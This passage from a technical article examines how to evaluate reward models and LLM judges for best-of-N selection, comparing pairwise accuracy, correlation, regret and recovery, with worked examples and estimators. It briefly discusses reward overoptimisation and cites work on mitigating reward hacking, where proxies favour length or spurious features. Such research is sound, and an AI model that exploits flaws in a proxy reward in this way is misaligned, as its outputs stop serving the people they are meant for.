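Judged by agreement, the Q-network is far behind the other two. Judged by regret, all three are about equally good, and the differences are within the variation between training runs. The explanation is that at least two of the five models were right in 78% of the training examples, so missing the target often cost nothing. Regret also reveals that none of the learned selectors was worth using, since always relying on the strongest single model did better. (Crosse and colleagues identified that model with hindsight, from the test data, which flatters it a little.)

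Statisticians have long distinguished the two quantities. In ranking and selection, the study of how to find the best of several designs from noisy measurements, top-1 accuracy is called the probability of correct selection and average raw regret is called the expected opportunity cost. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) treats them as alternative goals for allocating a fixed measurement budget. An experimenter who wants the best design will use measurements to distinguish nearly equal designs, which hardly matters to one who only wants to avoid choosing a much worse one.

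### A judge with a decent correlation and poor picks

The largest test of these differences on language model responses is the main benchmark in Landesberg's March 2026 preprint. It has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four candidate responses to each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote three of the responses, one of them under a different system prompt, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored each response separately, and the gold rewards were the reference scores stored with the data.

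| Measure | Result | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 | 0 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0 |
| Agreement on pairs, ties left out | 67.6% | 50% |
| Agreement on pairs, ties counted as half | 55.2% | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 25% |
| Recovery | 21.0% (95% interval 18.9–23.3%) | 0% |

A developer who saw only the correlation of 0.47, and not the recovery of 21.0%, might consider the judge good enough to select responses.

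Recovery is still higher than the top-1 figure would suggest. If the judge had found the best response 31.6% of the time and otherwise picked at random among the other three, recovery would have been only about 9%. The judge must therefore have tended to find the best response when the choice made a larger difference to gold reward, or to pick good runners-up when it missed. Ties in the gold reward may also explain some of the gap. When two responses tie for the highest gold reward, a random draw decides which one counts as the best, so even a perfect judge would sometimes be marked wrong without losing any recovery.

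### Differences between prompts and within them

The correlation over all responses is high because it reflects both how well the proxy predicts which prompts get good answers and how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. Only the ranking ability helps with selection.

An invented example with two prompts and two responses each shows how far correlation and regret can diverge. The gold rewards are 8 and 9 on the first prompt and 1 and 2 on the second. One proxy scores the same responses 9 and 8, then 2 and 1. Its correlation with the gold reward over the four responses is 0.96 because it also scores the first prompt's responses much higher than the second's, yet it picks the worse response both times. Another proxy scores them 1 and 2, then 8 and 9, and picks the better response both times despite a correlation of −0.96.

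Within-prompt correlation removes the prompt's influence. The evaluator subtracts each prompt's average proxy reward from its proxy rewards and its average gold reward from its gold rewards, then correlates the differences. In the example, this gives −1 for the proxy that always picks the wrong response and 1 for the proxy that always picks the right one.

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance of the judge's scores and 81% of the variance of the gold rewards. That leaves 26% and 19% for differences between responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts, and the variance shares determine the weights:

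overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The weights are about 0.77 for agreement about prompts and 0.22 for the within-prompt correlation. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes only 0.06 to the overall 0.47, and agreement about prompts contributes the other 0.41. If the variance shares and the agreement about prompts stayed the same, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of zero would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

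The weights depend on the test data. Landesberg also tested selection on 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, using correctness as the gold reward. Differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in gold reward. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, so the overall figure was much less misleading.

The main benchmark mixes responses from different models, while best-of-N sampling usually draws all candidates from one model. A pilot with four samples per prompt from a single Llama model gave an overall correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot used a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure could easily be far off.

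Pairwise accuracy avoids the confusion between prompts and responses when both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, because anything that shifts all the scores on that prompt cancels. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training. It compares learning to predict each response's reward with learning to predict the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Its regret guarantee depends only on the prediction error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average. Learning from differences removes the errors caused by prompt-level effects that the reward model can't represent. It isn't always better, because with some kinds of model the differences carry less information than the rewards themselves, which makes the estimates noisier.

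### Tied scores

The judge in the main benchmark also gave many responses the same grade, which made it much less able to choose between them. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible grades. Two responses to the same prompt got the same grade in about 67% of comparisons, but their gold rewards were equal in only 16%. On 99% of the prompts, at least two responses tied for the highest grade, so Landesberg's procedure picked one of them at random. A random pick from two or more responses finds the best one at most half the time, which limits top-1 accuracy to about 50%, however good the grades are otherwise.

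The judge's problem is that it gave responses of different quality the same grade. Landesberg partly blames the coarse scale, but 20 grades would be nearly enough if the judge spread its responses over them. A separate calculation in the same preprint held the judge's underlying noise fixed and varied only the number of grades. Going from a continuous scale to 20 grades lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. With five grades, recovery fell to 40.8%, while tie-aware pairwise accuracy fell only from 61.8% to 58.9%.

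When Landesberg had the judge grade each response five times and averaged the grades, the share of prompts with a tie for the top grade fell from 99% to 29% in a sample of 500, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Having the judge compare responses directly worked better. On the 3,662 pairs with different gold rewards but tied pointwise grades, the pairwise judge picked a winner 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. The model could evidently detect differences that its separate grades didn't reflect.

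Breaking ties can move accuracy and recovery in opposite directions. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores with a statistical model that also accounted for response length. On average, recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points while agreement on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points, probably because the adjustment broke many ties. Suppose a judge is right on 68% of the pairs it decides, and a new rule settles its ties correctly 55% of the time. Average agreement on decided pairs falls, but the picks improve because 55% is better than the 50% expected from picking at random.

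### Does better pairwise judging mean better selection?

The gains from pairwise judging with two candidates did not carry over reliably to four. With four candidates, there are six comparisons per prompt, and a rule is needed to pick one winner from the results. Landesberg tried this on 3,741 prompts with a rule that ranks responses by the comparisons they win. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% and top-1 accuracy from 31.8% to 40.8%, but almost none of these prompts had results for all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls the finding exploratory.

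A stricter test ran all six comparisons on every prompt, and pairwise judging lost.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, pointwise | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Pairwise judging also took more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery was 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main benchmark, a gap so large that the two tests can't involve the same task. Their recovery levels aren't comparable, but the direction was the same for both judges. A large improvement on pairs may not carry over to selecting from four responses, so a developer who plans to select from four should test that directly.

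### The advantages of accuracy

Accuracy has a practical advantage because it only requires a person to say which of two responses is better, while regret requires a gold reward in which the size of a difference is meaningful. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* makes a related theoretical argument that it is somewhat unnatural to assume a learned reward is numerically close to the true one when rewards are accessible only through comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the data needed to estimate reward values accurately can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

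If one response leads another by 8 points of gold reward, about one person in 3,000 would prefer the worse response. With a lead of 10 points, about one in 22,000 would. A few comparisons are enough to establish which response is better, but telling these two leads apart takes thousands. Regret gives the most weight to large gold differences, which comparisons measure least precisely. A gold reward model trained on comparisons may therefore give quite unreliable estimates of how much reward a bad pick loses.

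Accuracy also gets more information from each prompt, because five candidates give ten pairs but only one pick. The ten results aren't independent, so they don't provide ten times the information, but they do reduce the noise. In Landesberg's main benchmark, agreement on untied pairs was 17.6 points above chance, with a margin of error of 1.3 points, or 7% of that gap. Recovery was 21.0 points above chance, with a margin of 2.2 points, or 10%. Recovery would need about twice as many prompts to match the relative precision of pairwise agreement.

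A proxy's mistakes lower in the ranking can also help predict its mistakes at the top. Wen and colleagues sorted the responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N sampling, accuracy predicted the drop ratio best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from further down, even though best-of-N sampling aims for the responses at the top. This may be partly because their reward models differed in how many training labels had been flipped at random, and this noise probably makes a model less accurate at every level of quality. A proxy with a specific weakness among the best responses, such as a bias toward excessive length, could do well on a test of mediocre responses and still choose badly.

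Regret on one set of candidates can hide errors that matter on another, and accuracy can reveal them. The proxy that ranked the five candidates in the order 10, 0, 4, 5, 6 had no regret, but its accuracy was only 40%. If the language model hadn't produced the response worth 10, the proxy would have picked the one worth 0, and its recovery on the remaining four would have been −1.67.

Such errors matter more in training, because the algorithm adjusts the policy using the rewards of many responses, not only the highest one. A proxy that ranks a response worth 0 above one worth 6 can push the policy in the wrong direction even if it always ranks the best response first. Training also depends on how far apart the proxy rewards are, which affects neither accuracy nor regret. Razin and colleagues prove that a proxy with perfect accuracy, which would always pick the best of N, can still improve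 a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy is likely to generate.

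## How does the measure change with the number of candidates?

As N grows, the best candidate tends to get better, and the proxy's pick usually does too. Recovery measures the pick's improvement against the best candidate's, so it rises when the pick catches up and falls when it lags behind. In one simple case, which is a useful reference for real proxies, the two keep pace and recovery is the same at every N.

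### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose that the gold rewards of all the responses a language model might give to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, so that a scatter plot of the two forms an elliptical cloud. Rescaling the proxy reward doesn't change the pick, so let it have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among responses with a proxy reward of p, the average gold reward is then

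μ + ρσp

Each step up the proxy scale brings the same expected improvement in gold reward, even at the very top. Real proxies often lack this property.

Let m_N be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The pick has the highest of N proxy rewards, which is m_N on average, and the best candidate has the highest of N gold rewards, which is μ + σm_N on average. Therefore

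gain of the pick over the mean = ρσm_N

gain of the best candidate over the mean = σm_N

raw regret = (1 − ρ)σm_N

pooled recovery = ρσm_N / σm_N = ρ

The table shows the result for ρ = 0.6 and σ = 1.

| N | Gain of the best candidate (m_N) | Gain of the pick | Raw regret | Pooled recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.24 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
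| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 | 0.6 |

With the same proxy, raw regret is almost six times as large at N = 1,000 as at N = 2, because a larger sample contains better responses for the proxy to miss. Raw regrets measured at different N are therefore not comparable. Pooled recoveries are comparable as long as the rewards are roughly normal, even if σ and ρ differ between prompts, because pooled recovery is then the average of the ρ values weighted by σ, which does not depend on N.

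### From correlation to accuracy

The normal case also gives a formula for pairwise accuracy. For two responses to the same prompt, the differences in gold reward and in proxy reward are again jointly normal with correlation ρ. Up to scale, the gold difference is X and the proxy difference is ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables.

The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The gold difference is positive on one side of a line through the origin, the proxy difference is positive on one side of another such line, and the angle between the lines is arccos(ρ). The proxy orders the pair wrongly when the point falls in one of the two wedges where the signs disagree. Together the wedges take up 2·arccos(ρ) of the full angle 2π, so

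accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues study the same case, with a proxy reward that equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. They express accuracy as an integral and evaluate it numerically because they consider it too complex to solve analytically. The arcsine formula solves it exactly, with ρ = σ/√(σ² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise.

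| Pairwise accuracy | ρ, which is pooled recovery at any N | Per-prompt recovery at N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% adds 0.28 to pooled recovery, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds only 0.04. If real rewards were normally distributed, making a reward model more accurate once it had reached 90% would barely improve selection.

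The last column is 2 × accuracy − 1, or 2·arcsin(ρ)/π, by the identity for two candidates. It is lower than ρ because a normal proxy makes most of its mistakes on pairs with small gold differences, and per-prompt averaging counts these as heavily as mistakes on pairs with large differences. The gap closes as N grows because the available gain varies less between prompts relative to its size. For a weak proxy, per-prompt recovery is about 0.64ρ with two candidates, 0.82ρ with three and 0.93ρ with five, and it is within a few per cent of ρ from about ten candidates on. Per-prompt recovery may therefore rise by almost half between N = 2 and N = 5 even though the proxy is no better at choosing from five.

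### The "degree of overoptimization"

Wen and colleagues use their noise model to calculate something that resembles recovery but isn't the same. They define the degree of overoptimisation as the gold reward of the optimised policy divided by its proxy reward, with both rewards averaging zero before optimisation. In the noise model this ratio is

σ² / (σ² + s²) = ρ²

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the ratio is 0.5, but ρ is 0.71, so the pick achieves 71% of the possible improvement. Doubling every proxy reward also halves the ratio but does not change recovery. The name is misleading too, because a perfect proxy has the highest degree, 1.

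According to the noise model, accuracy determines the ratio, so all proxies should lie on one curve. When Wen and colleagues estimated the ratio for best-of-N sampling, some proxies lay well off it. They suggest that forms of overoptimisation other than simple noise contributed. That is plausible, but part of the mismatch may come from normalising the rewards before estimating the ratio. If this gave proxy and gold rewards the same spread, the normal model predicts an estimate of ρ instead of ρ². At an accuracy of 75%, ρ is 0.71 and ρ² is 0.5.

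### How well does the prediction fit real judges?

The normal model predicts that pooled recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg reports both numbers for five language models that judged the same sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% | −3.4 |
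| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% | +5.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 23.8% | −3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 18.6% | −4.4 |

The prediction is off by 3.5 points on average. The margin of error for recovery was about 2 points with the main benchmark's 5,000 prompts, so it should be about 7 with a tenth as many. All five differences are smaller than that. The fit is surprisingly good given that the judges' whole-number grades have many ties and are far from normally distributed.

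Landesberg also tabulates the within-prompt correlation a judge needs for a given recovery with four candidates: 0.17 for 25% recovery, 0.42 for 50% and 0.76 for 75%. Under the normal model, the required correlations would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Landesberg's table looks too optimistic at low correlations, because the judge in the main benchmark had a correlation of 0.27 but a recovery of only 21.0%.

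Other results in the same preprint fit the normal prediction less well.

| Test | Candidates | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 4 | 0.30 | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses | 2 | 0.62 | 49.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 0.63 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5.2 as gold | not stated | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with GPT-5.2 as gold | not stated | 0.29 | 2% |

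The last judge had about the same correlation as the one on the mathematics problems, yet it chose little better than chance. To see how this can happen, suppose that four candidates have normally distributed gold rewards and a judge can only spot the worst one. It gives that candidate a 0 and the others a 1, and one of those three is chosen at random. Its within-prompt correlation is 0.69, but its recovery is 0.33. A judge that can only spot the best candidate, and gives it a 1 and the others a 0, has the same correlation but a recovery of 1.

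Correlation depends equally on recognising good and bad responses, while selection depends only on recognising good ones. This probably explains the result on RewardBench 2. A judge that ranks the one right response first has perfect recovery, but its correlation is lower if it gives the three wrong ones different grades. GPT-4.1-nano may have shown the opposite pattern, although its low figure could also be due to a small sample.

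Recovery can fall as N grows. For the judge that only spots the worst candidate, it is 1/(N − 1), or 33% with four candidates and 3% with 32. Recovery didn't fall like this on the mathematics problems. It was 31.8% in the test with four candidates and about 30% in a test with 32, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 in both.

### Rare errors at the top of the scale

Under the normal model, the proxy is as informative about its highest-scoring responses as about any others. If it is less informative about those responses, recovery can collapse at large N even when the proxy is almost always right.

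Suppose a proxy orders responses perfectly, except that it ranks the 1% of responses with a certain feature above all others. The feature could be a confident opening phrase or an unusual layout, and it is unrelated to gold reward. About 2% of random pairs include a response with the feature, and in half of those pairs that response is the better one anyway. The proxy's pairwise accuracy is therefore about 99%.

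When the proxy chooses from N candidates, the probability that none has the feature is 0.99^N, and in that case the proxy picks the best one. Otherwise it picks one with the feature, which is worth no more on average than a random response. Pooled recovery is therefore 0.99^N. If gold rewards are normal with σ = 1, the gains are as follows.

| N | Gain of the best candidate | Gain of the pick | Pooled recovery |
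|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The gold reward of the pick rises until N is between 20 and 25, then falls most of the way back to the level of an unselected response, while its proxy reward keeps rising. A 1% error rate is enough to cause this overoptimisation. If responses with the feature were worse than average, the pick would end up worse than an unselected response. If their average gold reward were one standard deviation below the mean, for example, recovery would be about −0.25 at N = 256.

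A normal proxy with ρ = 0.5 is only 67% accurate, but it makes better picks than this 99% accurate proxy once N exceeds 69. By N = 256, even a normal proxy that is 55% accurate makes better picks than the 99% accurate one.

The problem is hard to detect with few candidates per prompt. With four candidates for each of 100 prompts, about four of the 400 responses would have the feature, and recovery would be 0.96. That figure would be badly wrong for N = 256. The pick from N candidates generally comes from roughly the top 1/N of the proxy's scale, so a test with four candidates gives little information about the top 1% of responses, and selection from several hundred candidates depends almost entirely on that top 1%.

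### Right-or-wrong gold rewards

When the gold reward is a correctness check, recovery can fall for a different reason. If each response is right with probability q, at least one of N candidates is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, so the best achievable result rises quickly with N and then levels off near 1, the maximum score.

Suppose q is 10% and the proxy's picks are right 40% of the time at both N = 8 and N = 32.

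| N | A single response is right | The pick is right | At least one candidate is right | Raw regret | Pooled recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 40% | 57% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 10% | 40% | 97% | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The user gets equally good answers in both cases. Recovery falls by almost half only because the larger sample nearly always contains a right answer, so perfect selection would gain more. Increasing N further would barely lower recovery, which can't fall below 0.33 while the picks stay right 40% of the time.

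A plateau like this arises when the proxy gives some wrong answers the same score as right ones. If 10% of responses are right, and the proxy gives its top score to all of them and to another 15% of responses that are wrong, then 40% of the top-scoring responses are right. The pick is right 36% of the time at N = 8 and 40% at N = 32, and increasing N further cannot raise that rate above 40%.

Pooled recovery can also change with N because prompts usually differ in difficulty. Pooled averaging weights each prompt by its available gain, 1 − (1 − q)^N − q. For an easy prompt with q = 0.5, this gain is 0.25 at N = 2 and 0.50 at N = 32. For a hard prompt with q = 0.05, it is about 0.05 at N = 2 and 0.76 at N = 32. The easy prompt therefore counts about five times as much as the hard one at N = 2, but only two thirds as much at N = 32. If a proxy is better at recognising right answers to easy questions,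 pooled recovery will fall as N grows even if recovery on each prompt stays the same.

### Best-of-K curves

Plotting the results over a range of N shows which of these patterns a proxy follows. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes such plots in a benchmark and calls them best-of-K curves, with K in place of N. The benchmark takes 2,555 prompts from five tests with automatic correctness checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models generated 32 responses, for a total of 81,760. Landesberg's mathematics problems come from this set.

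For every K from 1 to 32, the curve shows the average correctness of the response that a reward model picks from K random candidates. A second curve shows the share of prompts on which at least one candidate is right. The vertical distance between the two is raw regret. Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers:

- the maximum, which is the highest correctness the picks reach at any K;
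- the end score, which is their correctness at K = 32;
- the error, which is the squared difference between the gold reward of the pick and that of the best candidate, averaged over prompts and over all 32 values of K.

The maximum doesn't reflect overoptimisation, because a later fall in the score doesn't lower it. The difference between the maximum and the end score is the size of the fall. The squaring in the third number has no effect here, because gold rewards are 0 or 1 and so the difference between the best candidate and the pick is also 0 or 1. The error is therefore raw regret averaged over K.

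Frick and colleagues discarded prompts on which all 32 responses were right or all were wrong, and in most cases also those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right. As a result, perfect selection at K = 32 would get every remaining prompt right, and raw regret at that point is simply 1 minus the end score. The value at K = 1 is the success rate of a single response. Pooled recovery at K = 32 therefore needs only two points of the curve:

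pooled recovery = (end score − value at K = 1) / (1 − value at K = 1)

The filter also removes the hardest prompts, where the best achievable result would still be rising at K = 32. A developer with harder prompts should expect lower recovery than on the benchmark.

On MBPP-Plus, the coding test, many of the reward models overoptimised. They were also poor at ranking a right program above a wrong one. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward ordered 49% of the pairs correctly and InternLM2-7B-Reward 44%, while the best model reached 74%. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel scored 31%. If it prefers longer responses, as its name suggests, then the longer programs in this test were usually wrong, and a reward model that favours longer programs would pick wrong ones more often as K grew. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

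More recently, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between proxies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained a reward model that builds its score from a small number of non-negative factors. In their best-of-N test, a standard reward model showed overoptimisation as selection pressure grew, while the new model's proxy reward stayed in line with the gold reward. The new model's scores also correlated less with length (0.12, compared with 0.49 for the standard model) on a test set in which the worse responses are deliberately longer. But the new model was also more accurate, by about 5 points on held-out preference pairs when both had 40,000 training examples, so the comparison doesn't separate better behaviour at the top of the scale from better ranking in general.

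### The gold reward shapes the curve too

Wen and colleagues come closer to separating the two with their ten reward models that take turns as the gold model. They followed best-of-N sampling up to N = 1,280. With the model trained on unflipped labels as gold, the gold reward of the picks hardly fell at any point. With a model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, it fell noticeably for nearly all proxies. They report that pairs of models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently in this respect. (Their horizontal axis uses base-2 logarithms for the KL divergence, so the curves don't line up directly with those of Gao and colleagues.)

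The same experiment also tests the normal model. Two reward models have the same pairwise accuracy and correlation whichever one counts as gold. If rewards were normal, recovery would also stay the same when the models swapped roles. In the data of Wen and colleagues, the accuracies are symmetrical, but the normalised drop ratios show no obvious symmetry. So recovery must depend on something other than the correlation, most likely on how each model scores the other's highest-scoring responses. If model A gives very high scores to a few responses that model B scores as mediocre, A will pick those responses and do badly when B is the gold model. When the roles are reversed, B never picks those responses, so it misses the ones A scores highest.

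Aouad and colleagues examined the distribution of gold rewards over 8,192 responses to each of four test prompts, which they chose without looking at the rewards. The distribution wasn't normal for any of the four. Skewness, which is 0 for a normal distribution, ranged from −0.22 to −0.75 and was strongest on a creative-writing prompt. Negative skewness means that the tail of bad responses is longer than the tail of good ones.

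A short upper tail tends to raise recovery as N grows, because the best candidate's gold reward levels off and the pick's gold reward gets closer to it. For example, let z be normally distributed and let the gold reward be −exp(−0.24z), which has a skewness of about −0.75. If the correlation between the proxy reward and z is 0.5, pooled recovery is 0.52 at N = 4, 0.55 at N = 32 and 0.59 at N = 1,000. This increase is small compared with the collapse in recovery that rare errors can cause. Four prompts also provide little evidence for general claims, and they show only the gold rewards, while recovery depends on how proxy and gold rewards vary together, especially among the responses that the proxy ranks highest.

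The theory that Aouad and colleagues propose gives a reason to expect recovery to fall eventually. In their simplified model, gold rewards are normal and the developer learns about them only from M comparisons between responses. A comparison is informative only about the two responses in it, and only a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no method of selection can then gain more than

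σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

over the mean, however large N is. The gain of the best candidate, σm_N, has no such limit. Suppose that a proxy reaches its ceiling at N = 100 and its picks get neither better nor worse after that. By N = 1,000 the gain of the best candidate has grown from 2.51σ to 3.24σ, so recovery has fallen by 23%. As in the right-or-wrong example, the user has lost nothing.

### Choosing which N to report

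A recovery of 0.96 at N = 4 could come from a normal proxy with ρ = 0.96 or from the perfect proxy with the 1% flaw. At N = 256, the normal proxy's recovery is still 0.96 but the flawed proxy's is 0.08, so a curve from N = 4 to N = 256 distinguishes them. The curve should include the N that the developer plans to use and preferably some larger values, because a decline that begins just above the planned N could begin at or below it on a slightly different set of prompts.

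The gold rewards of the pick and of the best candidate should appear as separate lines, with recovery calculated from them. In the example with the 1% flaw, recovery falls from 0.95 to 0.82 between N = 5 and N = 20, but the gain of the pick rises from 1.11 to 1.53, so a developer who chose the N with the highest recovery would get much worse responses. Recovery is the right measure of how much a better proxy could add at a given N, but the choice of N should depend on the gold reward of the pick and the cost of sampling.

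More preference data should increase the best N. Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of pM. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is close to log N − 1 for large N, N should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a developer with ten times the data could use about ten times as many candidates. Their experiments support the theory's prediction of how high the gold reward can go, but this doesn't confirm the N at which it peaks. A developer who retrains a reward model on more data should therefore measure the curve again instead of scaling up the old N.

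## How is it estimated from a limited set of responses?

To measure recovery at many values of N, evaluators generate one pool of M responses to each prompt, score every response with both the proxy and the gold model, and reuse the pool for every N up to M. This avoids having to sample fresh responses for each N. Coste and colleagues used 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs to generate and score. Fresh samples for every N that is a power of two up to 8,192 would have required 16,383 responses per prompt and given only one pick per prompt at each N.

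### Averaging over every subset

Any N responses drawn at random from the pool are also a random sample from the language model, so the gold reward of the proxy's pick among them is an unbiased estimate of what best-of-N sampling achieves on that prompt. Averaging this estimate over all subsets of size N makes the fullest use of the pool.

With M = 32 and N = 8 there are 10,518,300 subsets, but sorting removes the need to list them. Arrange the responses by proxy reward, lowest first. Response i is the pick from a subset only if the subset contains it and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) subsets, so

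estimated gold reward of the pick = sum over i of [C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)] × gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gold reward of response i. The four answers to the sky question from the first section can serve as a pool with M = 4.

| Response, lowest proxy reward first | Gold reward | Weight at N = 2 | Weight at N = 3 | Weight at N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
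| A | 0.9 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |

At N = 2 the estimate is (0.1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7)/6 = 0.67. Sorting the responses by gold reward instead and applying the same weights gives the best achievable result. The order becomes D, B, C, A, and the estimate is (0.1 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.9)/6 = 0.70. The mean is 0.4 at every N because it is the plain average of the pool.

| N | Gold reward of the pick | Best achievable | Raw regret | Gain of the pick / available gain |
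|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a large pool, the values of C(a, b) become too big for ordinary arithmetic. The weights are easier to compute from the top response down. The top response has weight N/M, and the weight of response i − 1 is the weight of response i multiplied by (i − N)/(i − 1).

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, set out this derivation and credit the estimator to WebGPT, a 2021 project in which Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to answer questions with the help of a web browser. They also cite the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues for it. Their own experiment used 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to test whether subtracting a penalty for the reward model's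 uncertainty reduces overoptimisation. (Anyone copying their formula should know that they write N for the pool and n for the candidates, and that the formula adds up the prompts without dividing by their number.)

A more recent experiment on overoptimisation used smaller pools. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from each of three language models. This let them calculate what they call an exact expectation for any smaller number of candidates. It is exact in that choosing subsets at random adds no noise, but it still depends on which 256 responses the language model produced, so a new pool would give a somewhat different answer.

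A subset must not contain the same response twice. Some programs draw responses with replacement, as a bootstrap does, which makes N effectively smaller. Drawing 32 times with replacement from a pool of 32 gives only about 20 different responses on average and misses the best one 36% of the time.

The estimator also assumes that the responses in the pool are independent draws from the same source. For a training experiment, Frick and colleagues made responses more diverse by varying the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, between responses. An estimate from such a pool would describe best-of-N sampling from a mixture of temperatures, which may differ from best-of-N at any one of them. A pool with one response from each of several models is harder to interpret, because each subset of two is a choice between responses from two particular models.

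### From two averages to a ratio

The estimates of the pick's gain and the available gain are both unbiased. Pooled recovery divides the first by the second, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased.

The bias is easy to bound. Let A be the estimated available gain, averaged over prompts, and R the estimated recovery. Their product is the estimated gain of the pick, which is unbiased, so

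average of R = true recovery − covariance(R, A) / (true available gain)

The covariance of R and A can't exceed the product of their standard errors, so the bias divided by the standard error of R is at most the standard error of A divided by the true available gain. If the available gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation equal to its average, the limit is 5% of R's standard error with 400 prompts and 20% with 24. The bias is negligible in an evaluation with hundreds of prompts.

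To estimate per-prompt recovery, the evaluator has to compute it for each subset and then average, because both the mean and the best gold reward change from one subset to the next. In the sky example, the available gain is 0.1 for the pair A and C but 0.5 for the pair A and D. Five of the six pairs give a recovery of 1 and one gives −1, so the average is 0.67, compared with 0.89 in the table above. Since N is 2, this average also equals twice the pairwise accuracy of 5/6, minus 1. With M = 32 and N = 4, a computer can quickly list all 35,960 subsets. For larger N, a thousand or so random subsets per prompt are enough.

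It is also reasonable to divide the two averages for each prompt, as the table does, and then average the results over prompts. This measure is usually less noisy, but it should have its own label because it can differ this much from per-prompt recovery.

### Why precision falls as N approaches M

When N equals M, there is only one subset, so the response with the highest proxy reward has all the weight. The other M − 1 affect the estimate only by scoring lower. A standard measure of this concentration is the effective number of responses, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a pool of 256, it decreases as N grows, as shown below.

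| N | Effective number of responses per prompt |
|---|---|
| 4 | 111 |
| 32 | 15 |
| 128 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 |

As a rule of thumb, the number is about 2M/N when N is well below M, so a pool at least four times as large as the largest N of interest seems sensible. More prompts can compensate for a small pool. Doubling the number of prompts halves the variance of the average gains, while doubling the pool reduces only the variance from sampling responses, not the variance between prompts.

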